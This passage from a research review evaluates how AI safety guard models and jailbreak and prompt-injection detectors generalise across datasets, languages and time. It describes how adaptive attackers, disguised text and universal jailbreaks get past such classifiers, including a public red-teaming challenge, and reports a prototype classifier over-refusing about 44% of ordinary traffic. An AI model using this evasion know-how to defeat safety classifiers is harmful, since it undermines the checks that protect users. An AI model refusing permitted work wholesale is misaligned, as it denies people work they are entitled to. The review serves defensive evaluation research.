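The detector does have trouble with some prompt injections. In Protect AI's own test on datasets left out of training, it caught 99.7% of attacks. It caught only 49% in Li and Liu's test, and 8% of the injections that Fomin took from documents, emails and tool outputs. The two lower results are better evidence of poor generalisation than the zero on JailbreakBench, because their prompts are closer to what the detector was built for.

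GuardNet, a group of three small neural networks, fell from an F1 of 0.92 on the 50 private prompts to 0.71 on JailbreakBench. The 0.92 is too high because the researchers chose the threshold on the same 50 prompts. The 0.71 is only slightly better than the score from flagging every prompt, and at that threshold GuardNet flagged 53% of the benign requests.

### Small classifiers against released guards

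An earlier comparison shows how hard it is to separate the effect of unfamiliar data from the effects of other differences between test sets. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested 15 defences in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*; a 2024 workshop version of the paper covered 18 defences. They trained four small classifiers on 18 datasets, most of them public, then tested every defence on held-out prompts from those datasets and on prompts from nine others.

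The first two rows of the table are classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, and the other three are released detectors. The FPRs follow from the published precision, recall and prompt counts:

| Detector | Recall, 18 datasets | Recall, nine others | FPR, 18 datasets | FPR, nine others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on word counts | 61.8% | 39.6% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 91.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
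| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91.6% | 94.4% | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% | 49.7% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Protect AI's detector | 21.7% | 55.1% | 0.6% | 1.5% |

Because Zizzo and colleagues did not train the released detectors, these can serve as a rough control for other differences between the two sets. All three raised more than twice as many false alarms on the nine other datasets, so part of DeBERTa's increase probably did not come from its training data. Which set of attacks was harder depended on the detector, since recall rose for some and fell for others.

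F1 overstates the drop because attacks made up 16% of the first test set and 3.5% of the second. Granite Guardian's F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.56 even though it caught a larger share of the attacks in the second set.

On the nine other datasets, DeBERTa's F1 of 0.67 was higher than Granite Guardian's 0.56 and Llama Guard 2's 0.47, although DeBERTa is far smaller. Zizzo and colleagues suggest that public datasets may cover the variety of jailbreaks well enough, in which case a small classifier is an adequate defence that needs little compute. Alternatively, they suggest that larger guards may handle new attacks better, but the public data are too limited to show it. Neither their experiment nor later tests that reuse the same public datasets can show which explanation is correct.

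### Newer comparisons: replies and other languages

Most of the newer comparisons come from teams that were also releasing a guard of their own, so their results for competitors deserve some caution. The differences between test sets are nevertheless large. *RealGuard* (2026) gives the following F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for classifying a chatbot's replies:

| Guard | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | XSTest |
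|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 45 | 68 | 71 | 85 | 90 |
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 44 | 70 | 67 | 82 | 89 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode | 71 | 87 | 79 | 87 | 92 |

All three guards did worst on SafeRLHF and best on XSTest. This suggests that much of the variation comes from the datasets, for instance how hard the replies are to judge or what is labelled harmful. Contamination could still explain some of Qwen3Guard's lead on particular datasets.

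Even the type of error a guard mostly makes can change from one dataset to another. On *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of prompts, reasoning and final replies, Google's ShieldGemma guards had much higher recall than precision. In Young's test, ShieldGemma-9B missed about two thirds of the harmful prompts but rarely flagged a benign one.

Reply classifiers can also learn a shortcut that prompt classifiers cannot, which is to judge the user's prompt and ignore the reply. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes a guard trained to monitor a reply as the chatbot writes it. In the original training data, 98% of the unsafe replies were harmful from the first word or word fragment, so the guard could do well by using this shortcut.

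To test for this, Lenin and colleagues paired a safe reply with an unsafe one to the same prompt. Their guard classified both correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right, but a guard that judges only the prompt gives both replies the same label and always gets one wrong. The tested guard's average F1 on six public benchmarks was still 72.8 out of 100. The researchers then trained it further, including on replies that turn harmful partway through, and averaged the old and new models, which raised the F1 to 83.6. They found the shortcut in their own guard, and other companies' guards may not share it.

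Several guards also do much worse on some multilingual benchmarks than on others. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B, in its loose mode, had an F1 for prompts of 0.84 on PolyGuardPrompts and 0.52 on RTP-LX. Llama Guard 3's recall fell from 58% to 29%, while its precision stayed at about 95%. These drops may reflect another mismatch between a guard's task and its test, because RTP-LX collects toxic prompts. For replies, however, Llama Guard 3 had a higher F1 on RTP-LX than on PolyGuardPrompts.

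The English and Russian prompt injections used by Oblakov and colleagues isolate the effect of language better, because they are translations of the same prompts. Llama Guard 3-8B caught 71% in English and 60% in Russian, and Llama Guard 4 caught 66% and 53%. But Qwen3Guard-8B caught 83% in English and 90% in Russian, so the loss of recall outside English was not general. The test has no benign prompts, so a guard could score higher in Russian by flagging more Russian text.

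Disguised text was harder for many guards to classify. Oblakov and colleagues altered Russian requests in eight ways, such as writing them in Latin letters or with the wrong keyboard layout. The share of harmful requests that Qwen3Guard-8B missed rose from 8% to 15%. For Llama Guard 4, that share fell from 38% to 16%, but false alarms rose from 7% to 24%, so the changes seem to have made it more likely to flag any request.

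Qwen3Guard-8B missed 26% of harmful replies in Russian, and Llama Guard 4 missed 69%. Oblakov and colleagues gave the guards each reply on its own, as if a user had written it, so the guards may work better when they are also given the question.

### Separating the explanations

A developer can measure contamination by training the same guard twice, with and without the benchmark's prompts. Outsiders can instead rewrite each public prompt so that the request and the label stay the same but the wording is new. They would also need a control classifier whose training data contain neither version. The estimated effect of contamination is then

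(public recall − new recall) for the guard − (public recall − new recall) for the control.

For example, if the guard's recall fell by 40 points and the control's by 30, contamination might explain 10 points of the guard's drop and the harder wording the other 30. One control would not be enough, because Zizzo and colleagues found that the same change of test set raised one detector's recall and lowered another's. The researchers would also have to check that the detectors' false-positive rates had not changed.

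Using recent prompts is simpler but less reliable. Recent publication does not guarantee that a test set is clean, as *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes, and new benchmarks often reuse old prompts. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes test sets for six new threats that the guards under test had not seen, drawn mostly from a working service's traffic. This reduces the risk of contamination, but the new threats may be harder than those in public benchmarks. Once researchers publish such a set, developers can train later guards on it. A contamination check can find only past overlap, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that it cannot certify that a benchmark will stay clean.

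Researchers can detect a task mismatch by testing each detector on public and new prompts, both of the kind it was built for and of other kinds. For Protect AI's detector, they would need newly written English prompt injections as well as harmful requests. If it caught the new injections but missed both public and new harmful requests, the problem would be a task mismatch. If it caught public injections but missed new ones, the cause would be contamination or difficulty, and the rewritten prompts could help tell which.

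Each set also needs enough benign prompts, written in the same style as the harmful ones. Young's new set had only ten benign prompts, so one false alarm would raise a guard's false-positive rate by ten percentage points.

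## Datasets that disagree about what counts as harmful

Two datasets can give the same prompt opposite labels, and both labels can be correct under each dataset's own rules. A classifier that learned one dataset's rules perfectly would then lose accuracy on the other, even if it relied on no shortcuts. Testing a detector on a task it wasn't built for is the extreme case, but datasets with the same stated purpose also disagree. Intrusion researchers face a similar question when they decide whether an empty connection is an attack.

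### Two policies and ten prompts

A school's homework chatbot might have to refuse dangerous requests, sexual content and insults. A chatbot for adults might have to refuse dangerous requests and personal medical questions but let users swear and write erotic fiction.

| Prompt | School policy | Adult policy |
|---|---|---|
| Asks how to build a pipe bomb | Harmful | Harmful |
| Asks for help getting into a neighbour's bank account | Harmful | Harmful |
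| Asks for a fake charity appeal | Harmful | Harmful |
| Calls the chatbot a useless idiot | Harmful | Acceptable |
| Asks for a sex scene for a novel | Harmful | Acceptable |
| Asks how many sleeping pills to take | Acceptable | Harmful |
| Asks why bridges sway in the wind | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Asks for a soup recipe | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Asks how miners used explosives in 1900 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
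| Asks for a translation of a letter | Acceptable | Acceptable |

A classifier that is perfect under the school's policy flags the first five prompts. Under the adult policy, its accuracy is 70% (seven of ten), its recall is 75% (three of four), and its false positive rate is 33% (two of six).

Changing the threshold could fix only some of these errors. If the classifier scores the insult and the sex scene below the dangerous requests, a higher threshold would remove both false alarms and raise accuracy to 90%. But any threshold low enough to catch the question about sleeping pills would bring them back.

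### Early evidence from hate speech

Researchers who study hate speech and toxic comments encountered this problem before guard models existed. At first they mostly examined how dataset makers had collected posts. Abuse is rare in a random sample, so many makers search for posts on topics that attract it. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, studied the effects of this sampling in six datasets.

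One of the six, Waseem and Hovy's popular collection of 16,165 tweets, contains many sexist remarks about women as football commentators. "Commentator", "football" and "announcer" are among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse in the collection. Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on these tweets and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were.

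They also trained and tested the same type of classifier on different pairs of datasets. The table gives the macro-F1, multiplied by 100, for three of them:

| Trained on | Same dataset | Wikipedia comments | Near-random tweets | Waseem and Hovy's tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 88.2 | – | 85.8 | 60.3 |
| Near-random tweets | 87.3 | 84.7 | – | 64.8 |
| Waseem and Hovy's tweets | 80.5 | 61.2 | 60.9 | – |

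Performance fell only slightly when classifiers were moved between Wikipedia and Twitter, but it fell a great deal between two collections of tweets. Wiegand and colleagues attribute this to the topic searches. They merged all the datasets' categories into "abuse" and "no abuse", which they say removes the differences between labelling schemes, but merging does not change where the original labellers drew the line. Waseem and Hovy's labels cover only sexism and racism, so an ordinary insult that counts as abuse in another dataset may count as harmless in theirs. The football test avoids this problem because the researchers read the new tweets themselves.

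Classifiers can rely on clues about the author as well as the topic. One user wrote 99% of the racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, so a classifier could learn to recognise that user's style instead of racism. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) measured the effect on two detectors with published F1 scores of 93 and 94 on this dataset.

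Both scores depended on leakage. One detector had learned its word features from both the training and test tweets. The other used data in which hateful tweets had been duplicated before the split, so some copies fell on both sides. Without these mistakes, the macro-F1 was 73 for the first detector and 80 for the second. When Arango and colleagues also kept each user's tweets on one side of the split, the scores fell to 44 and 35, and the detectors caught only 15% and 4% of the hateful tweets. The labels came from the same dataset throughout, so a change of definition cannot explain this fall.

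The detectors scored a macro-F1 of 47 on a separate dataset about hatred of women and immigrants, perhaps partly because the definition of hate had changed. Arango and colleagues tried to improve this by limiting each user to 250 tweets per class and adding hateful tweets by other people. The F1 for hateful tweets rose from 21 to 53 for one detector and from 22 to 62 for the other. However, flagging every tweet as hateful would have scored 59, and the retrained detectors flagged 58% and 68% of the harmless tweets. Much of the gain therefore came from flagging more tweets, whether hateful or harmless.

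In *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize...?*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) converted the labels of nine public datasets to a common scheme and analysed 1,698 classifiers. Classifiers trained on "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" posts transferred better than those trained on "hate speech". The training and target categories helped predict how well a classifier would transfer, as did the share of words in the new dataset that were missing from the old one. Good performance on the original dataset was necessary for good transfer but not sufficient.

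### A random day on Twitter

A dataset built by searching for abusive topics is unlike the posts that a moderation system examines. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses random samples of 20,000 tweets from 21 September 2022 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three trained annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral.

Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall. Public detectors averaged 9.4% on these tweets, compared with 40% on older academic datasets and 87.2% on a set of short test sentences. The detectors' ability declined less than these figures suggest, because average precision also falls when hateful content is rarer. Only 0.7% of the random tweets were hateful, so random guessing would have scored about 0.7%.

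Differing definitions explain part of the poor result. The annotators counted an insult as hateful only if it attacked someone for belonging to a group, so a detector trained to find toxic language in general could be right under its own rules when it flagged other insults. There were between 2.5 and 19 offensive tweets for every hateful one, and offensive tweets made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in an average sample.

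A definition of hate speech restricted to traits such as race and religion would also exclude attacks on political groups. These attacks made up as much as 66% of the hateful tweets in German, including one that calls the Greens vermin. Tonneau and colleagues found political hate over-represented among the tweets that detectors missed and suggest that academic datasets contain too little of it.

The detector that did best for Nigeria was trained on labels whose definition partly matched the one HateDay's annotators used. Its average precision was 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective API, the older moderation tool. It had also trained on Nigerian posts, so familiar vocabulary may explain some of its lead. Other mistakes would be errors under any plausible definition, such as when detectors gave high scores to tweets that mentioned someone else's hateful remark without endorsing it.

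### What guard models treat as harmful

Guard models now cover many kinds of harm besides abuse, which gives their makers more to disagree about. *DynaGuard* (2025), which introduces a guard that follows rules written by its user, compares the labels in several earlier datasets. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, combined nine datasets into a benchmark called GuardZoo. The table includes both that benchmark and the guard in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an earlier version of the guard that learned to judge the prompt and ignore the reply:

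| Dataset or guard | What it covers | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Real conversations with chatbots | Harmful or not, plus a label for jailbreaks |
| BeaverTails | Chatbot replies | 14 kinds of harm |
| Qwen3Guard | Prompts and replies | Nine, including political falsehoods, copyright violations and "unethical acts" such as insults |
| GuardZoo | Conversations and records of what agents did | 15, including violations of an agent's rules |
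| HaloGuard 1.0 | Prompts | 29 harmful and 17 harmless policies, with 2,940 subcategories |

An agent that deletes emails without permission breaks a rule in GuardZoo, but its action may fit none of the categories in a dataset about dangerous or abusive text. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guards on the published rules of real platforms. On Instagram's rules, the guards' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. The second score may be lower partly because few guards had trained on that category.

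Even when two datasets share a category, they can draw the line in different places. Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes, which differ only in how they count "controversial" prompts, offer a simple way to see this. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives these F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for the 8B model:

| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
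| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |

The underlying model is the same, so a developer who tested only the strict mode might wrongly conclude that it had failed to generalise from Aegis to ToxicChat. The developers attribute the reversal to stricter labelling rules in Aegis, but different base rates may cause some of it, because they affect F1.

They also report an average of 90.0 across seven benchmarks, using the better mode for each. But a company has to choose a mode without knowing which labels an evaluator will apply. Using one mode for all seven, the average is 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below the 87.0 of a competing guard, PolyGuard.

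The developers created the "controversial" label by training models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, then applying the label where the models' predictions conflicted. The label therefore does not record disagreement between actual policies. Two modes can represent more or less caution, but they cannot represent the school and adult policies above, because each policy is stricter about different things.

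### How often labellers agree

Relabelling can change a large share of a dataset. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), new annotators judged prompts from WildGuardMix, a common source of training data for guards, and matched the original label on 72.5% of them. They changed 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. A classifier that reproduced every original label would score 72.5% against the new ones, close to the 70% in the worked example. Changes from safe to harmful were more common for adversarial prompts (18.7%) than for the others (7.0%).

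Automated judges can agree on most items and still disagree about which ones are harmful. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard and a judge based on a DeepSeek model agreed on 361 of 400 chatbot replies, or 90%. Most of that agreement came from the 325 replies that both considered safe. Of the 75 replies that at least one judge called unsafe, both called only 36 unsafe.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found an agreement of 0.75 between GPT-based and Llama-based judges on HarmBench, and 0.81 on a smaller safety test. The 16 chat models it compared changed rank substantially depending on how the researchers counted ambiguous replies. With the GPT-based judge, a model's best and worst ranks differed by an average of 7.4 places.

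Labels also depend on whether the annotator judges a prompt alone or together with the reply. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected 41,944 prompt-reply pairs from seven chat models. Only 3.7% of the pairs were harmful, and prompt labels agreed weakly with labels for the whole exchange. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful reply from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven. A prompt's label therefore cannot replace a label for a particular model's reply.

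### Finding the cause of a low score

When a classifier's answer differs from a dataset's label, an evaluator needs to distinguish between three causes:

- Detection failure: the classifier is wrong under the policy that the evaluator wants it to enforce.
- Different definition: the dataset's label follows its own rules, but those rules differ from the evaluator's policy.
- Labelling error: the label is wrong even under the dataset's own rules.

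The evaluator can separate them by relabelling a random sample under one written policy. The labellers should not see the old labels or the classifier's answers. Suppose they relabel 200 items from a new dataset on which the classifier's accuracy appears to be 75%:

| | Old label kept | Label changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier agreed with old label | 144 | 6 | 150 |
| Classifier disagreed with old label | 18 | 32 | 50 |

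Under the chosen policy, the classifier has 18 + 6 = 24 detection failures, counting both missed attacks and false alarms, so its accuracy is 88%. The labellers then check the old versions of the 38 changed labels against the dataset's own guidelines. If 30 of them followed the guidelines, those 30 were differences of definition and the other eight were labelling errors. Without the original guidelines, the evaluator cannot tell these two groups apart.

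The sample must include items on which the classifier seemed to be right. If the labellers had checked only the 50 apparent mistakes, they would have found 18 failures and estimated the accuracy at 91%. HaloGuard's developers likewise checked only apparent failures, reviewing 1,420 of them. They concluded that the benchmark had mislabelled 77% of the missed attacks but only 3% of the false alarms. They judged the items by their own rules, so some of the labels they rejected may have been correct under the benchmark's rules.

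A detection failure may come from a shortcut, a new kind of attack, or a badly placed threshold. Relabelling only removes disputes over labels. Experiments with edited prompts or new thresholds can then test these other explanations.

GuardZoo comes close to applying this method on a large scale. Mo and colleagues had three language models relabel 32,460 items under one set of 15 categories. The models' labels matched completely for 62% of the items, and people decided the remaining 12,327. These include items that the models all labeled unsafe but put in different categories.

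Mo and colleagues then trained several guards on data from seven of the nine sources and tested them on the other two, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. Accuracy fell from 88–89% on familiar sources to 81–85% on the new ones. The F1 for unsafe items fell much further, from about 91 to between 37 and 66, partly because unsafe items were rarer in the new test data. The published accuracies and F1 scores imply that about 60% of the familiar test items were unsafe, compared with 15% to 24% of the new ones.

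By the same calculation, the further-trained Qwen3Guard-8B caught more than 90% of unsafe items from familiar sources but only 23% to 35% from new ones. All the items shared a labeling scheme, so different definitions of harm are unlikely to explain most of the gap. Llama Guard 3-8B caught at least 60% of unsafe items from the new sources.

### Giving the policy to the model

If a guard could apply any written policy, developers would not have to retrain it for each new definition of harm. Llama Guard's input already includes a list of forbidden categories, but newer models accept much freer instructions. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a three-billion-parameter model that takes a plain-language question about text or an image and returns a safety score. Its F1 score was 91.3% on its developers' own test of fine-grained policies and averaged 84.9% on text safety benchmarks.

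*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) uses general language models without further training. The system retrieves passages from policy documents, one model argues that a reply is harmful, another defends it, and a judge decides. When the researchers replaced the safety documents with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism, the system classified 90 of 100 edits correctly. This shows that it can do an unrelated task, but not how much it relied on the rules, because the models may be able to recognize vandalism without them.

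Ordinary benchmarks provide little evidence on that question. Suleymanov and colleagues tested their debate system on eight safety datasets. The version built on Llama averaged 86% accuracy, as did the same Llama model when prompted to reason about each item without the debate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which takes a policy as part of its input, averaged 82%, while WildGuard, a guard with fixed rules, averaged 86%. A policy-following model can lose points on such a test by correctly applying a policy that differs from the dataset's labels.

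On the ten prompts above, a model that ignored its instructions and always applied the school's policy would still score 70% under the adult policy, because only three labels change. Only those three prompts test whether the model follows the policy it was given. Researchers could build a better test by collecting many prompts like them, giving the model each one under both policies, and counting how often both answers are correct.

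Success on that test would greatly reduce the problem of different definitions, provided the evaluator could supply each dataset's rules. It would not help a guard detect harmful requests in unfamiliar forms, since a model can correctly apply a ban on bomb-making instructions to direct requests and still miss a request for them inside a role-play. It would not correct wrong labels either, and even a written policy leaves some cases open. When three people labelled attack responses for CourtGuard under one published safety policy, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.786, where 1 is perfect agreement.

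## Attacks that change over time or in response

Nearly all the tests described so far used attacks collected before the test began. Once a detector is in use, its inputs change as new attack tools and services appear and habits shift, even if nobody is trying to get past that detector in particular. Some attackers also find out what a detector blocks and then try something else. A cross-dataset test does not directly measure how well a detector handles either kind of change, even when the second dataset is newer than the first.

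### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary change over time. Their dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. The benign prompts come from WildChat, a collection of dated, real conversations with a chatbot.

Jailbreaks with reliable dates are harder to find. About 3,000 of the 3,900 come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on reusable templates, each with a gap for a harmful request. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site and assumed that each of its 76 usable templates appeared on the day it received the most votes. For each day, they drew ten templates at random and filled each gap with a different harmful request. Each draw was equally likely to favour the templates with the most votes, as a casual user might, or those gaining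 votes fastest, as an experienced user might. The other 900 jailbreaks are dated posts, mostly from prompt-sharing sites and forums such as Reddit, which they relabelled largely by hand. Most of the dates therefore come from a model of how people choose jailbreaks rather than from records of actual use.

The researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to detect jailbreaks using the first month of data, then left it unchanged. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The size of this rise is uncertain because the figures come from a single training run. In ten repeated runs, the model caught an average of 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period, with a margin of error of two percentage points.

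For an operator, this would mean about 27 times as many jailbreaks getting through. But the detector still caught 94.5% of jailbreaks, and its detection rate fell far less than in most of the cross-dataset tests. Fomin's probe, for example, flagged only 42.8% of HarmBench when that dataset was left out of training.

### Why the decline was so small

One reason is that many later jailbreaks were not new. Each JailbreakChat template appears about 40 times on average, and popular ones kept their votes, so a prompt from December could use a template already in the training data. Piet and colleagues do not give separate results for new templates. If half of the last month's jailbreaks used old templates and the detector caught them all, it would have missed 11% of the rest.

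The sources also stayed the same from the first month to the last. Nearly all the jailbreaks came from the two jailbreak collections and nearly all the benign prompts from WildChat, so any difference in style between these sources would have remained a useful clue.

A comparison with Meta's first Prompt Guard suggests that training on familiar sources helped. At a 1% FPR on this dataset, Prompt Guard caught 86.9% of the jailbreaks, while the detector trained on the first month caught 98.0%. This 11-point gap is larger than the decline over nine months. But Prompt Guard is a much smaller model, so the training data may not explain the whole gap.

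The detector did fail on new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested it on two types of automatically generated jailbreak that were absent from their dataset. Of the attacks that drew a harmful reply, it caught 10% of one type and 14% of the other, even with regular retraining. The labels may explain part of this failure. Openly harmful requests from WildChat could be labelled benign if they contained no jailbreak, so the detector may have learned to pass harmful requests unless it recognised a jailbreak. A detector of harmful requests might have done better.

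### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Regular retraining recovered almost everything the detector had lost on the main dataset. Each week, the current detector labelled all the new prompts. The researchers added these to the training data, treated the labels as correct, and trained a new detector on everything collected so far. People labelled only the first month's prompts. Retraining raised recall over the whole period from 95.8% to 99.7% at an FPR of 0.1%, the same recall as weekly retraining with correct labels.

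This works if each week's jailbreaks are similar enough to earlier ones for the current detector to recognise them. It also needs a good starting point, as the recall figures show:

| Human-labelled data at the start | FPR | Never retrained | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.3% | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One month | 1% | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
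| One week | 1% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |

With only one week of human labels, retraining helped less at the lower FPR and slightly reduced recall at the higher one. Retraining monthly instead of weekly reduced recall from 97.3% to 95.6% at an FPR of 0.3%, almost the same as with no retraining. If a detector that trains on its own labels passes a new kind of attack as benign, the next version trains on that attack as an example of a harmless prompt.

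To find such attacks, Piet and colleagues added a monitor that looks at replies. When a chatbot gives a harmful reply, the monitor replaces the request in the user's prompt with ten other harmful requests and checks whether the chatbot answers those too. It caught 51% of the successful attacks of one new type and 79% of the other. On the main dataset, it caught only 81.5% of jailbreaks at an FPR of 1%, so it is better suited to finding examples for people to review than to replacing the detector.

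*Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) reports 13 intrusion-detection experiments that replayed traffic in the order it was recorded. In all of them, installing every retrained detector did at least as well as keeping the original. Retraining caused harm in some of the study's other experiments, which did not use real traffic in time order.

### Training on older traffic and testing on newer

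When intrusion detectors are trained on older traffic and tested on newer traffic, the network often changes along with the date. Elangovan, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Temporal and Semantic Generalization of Intrusion Detection Models*, used four datasets collected between 2017 and 2024. Their five models had a macro-F1 of 0.84 to 0.96 when trained and tested on the same dataset. When models trained on office traffic from 2017 were tested on traffic from connected devices in 2023 and 2024, the F1 fell by about 0.20 to 0.27.

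An office network and a network of connected devices would differ even if recorded on the same day, so we cannot attribute this loss to age alone. Testing in the opposite direction can help separate the effect of age from that of other differences, because ageing should not make a detector trained on newer data fail on older data. Cantone and colleagues found that detectors trained on the 2018 data also did badly on the 2017 data, so much of the failure between those datasets must have another cause.

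Splitting one dataset by time keeps the network fixed. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) did this with CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which covers ten days of recording. Three kinds of classifier labeled each flow as benign or as a specific type of attack. Their macro-F1 was 0.79 to 0.82 with a random split, and about the same when they were trained on the earliest 60% of each attack and tested on the rest. It fell to about 0.02 when they were trained on the earliest 60% of the whole dataset.

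In the last result, seven attack types were missing from the training data because the attacks had run on different days, so the collapse can't be attributed to time alone. A classifier cannot assign a label it was never trained on, so its score on those types is necessarily zero. It could still have flagged them as some other attack, but the published scores for the random forest imply that most of the flows it labelled benign were attacks, so it missed many of the new ones.

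*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) found a similar contrast in a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. Three detectors trained on the earliest 70% of each attack caught 96.2% to 99.8% of later examples and flagged 1.4% to 1.6% of later benign traffic, against a target of 1%. When the researchers left one kind of attack at a time out of training, a random forest detected an average of 70% of the missing attack, XGBoost 37% and a neural network 18%.

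Neither dataset can show what happens over months or years because, as *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out, no way of splitting a single snapshot can reveal long-term change. Traffic can also change quickly. In *SEROA* (2026), three published classifiers that identify the online service behind encrypted traffic had a macro-F1 above 90% with a random split, but about 75% when trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic. The task was not attack detection, but the result suggests that ordinary traffic can change enough to matter.

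A small labelled sample from the new period can repair some failures. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* also took a random forest trained on the 2018 data and tested it on two days of flooding attacks from a later dataset. The MCC was slightly below zero on both days. After the study adjusted the scores using labelled flows from the start of each day, the MCC rose to about 0.71 on one day but no higher than 0.26 on the other. On the day with the larger gain, the detector already ranked attacks and benign flows fairly well and mainly needed a new threshold. On the other day, its ranking was poor, and adjusting the scores could not fix that.

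### Opponents who learn what gets through

Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers either did not know about the detector or did not try to evade it. Under that assumption, Q, the distribution of data the detector receives, is fixed in advance. If the attacker adapts, Q depends on the detector, because the attacker keeps the attacks that the detector misses.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of the attacks in a fixed test, and each new attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past it. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

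1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. The attacker can then reuse the successful attempt, and the detector may miss it every time. Real attempts are not independent. Someone who learns from each failure will succeed sooner, while someone whose ideas are all alike may never succeed.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers who adapted to the defence defeated many jailbreak and prompt-injection defences that had done well on fixed sets of attacks. A high score on a fixed set is therefore little evidence of how a defence would fare against a determined attacker, but a low score is still informative because attackers can use those known attacks without adapting.

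### Classifiers trained from a written policy

Anthropic's classifiers for its Claude models are the best counterexample to the failures on public datasets. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with a written policy instead of a collection of prompts. The policy, which they call a constitution, lists forbidden and allowed kinds of content. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The researchers turned it into classifiers in four steps:

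1. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies that cover the categories in the policy.
2. Another model removes any refusals from this material.
3. The researchers increase its variety with translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. They add a pool of benign text, then train one classifier for prompts and another that checks replies as the chatbot writes them.

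This avoids some of the problems with public datasets. Both classes follow the same policy, and much of the material in both comes from the same generator, so a prompt's source is a weaker clue to its label. Including examples of allowed content improved detection by more than 40% at a fixed limit on false positives.

Generated text can contain its own artefacts, as Shire and Kim found with their machine-written prompts, and testing on more generated text would not expose them. Anthropic also tested the classifiers on attacks by people and on real users' conversations, neither of which came from the generator.

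### Thousands of hours of red-teaming

Red-teamers are people who try to break a system on its developer's behalf. Anthropic gave 405 of them access to a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get answers to all ten dangerous questions it had chosen. About 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

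But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. A later version, limited to chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. When Sharma and colleagues tested that version on about 10,000 automatically generated jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The paper's abstract mentions the 3,000 hours and the 0.38% close together, but they describe different systems.

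In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its classifiers that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web page on the 2025 classifiers reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the next two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Attacks were easier than they would normally be because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. The same method had stopped more than 95% of a fixed set of attacks, but participants still broke this system within days.

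*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the next three systems. The first replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the prompt and reply together. The second added a cheaper classifier to screen all traffic, and the third used an activation probe for the screening. In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer:

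| System | Red-team attempts | Serious flaws found | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
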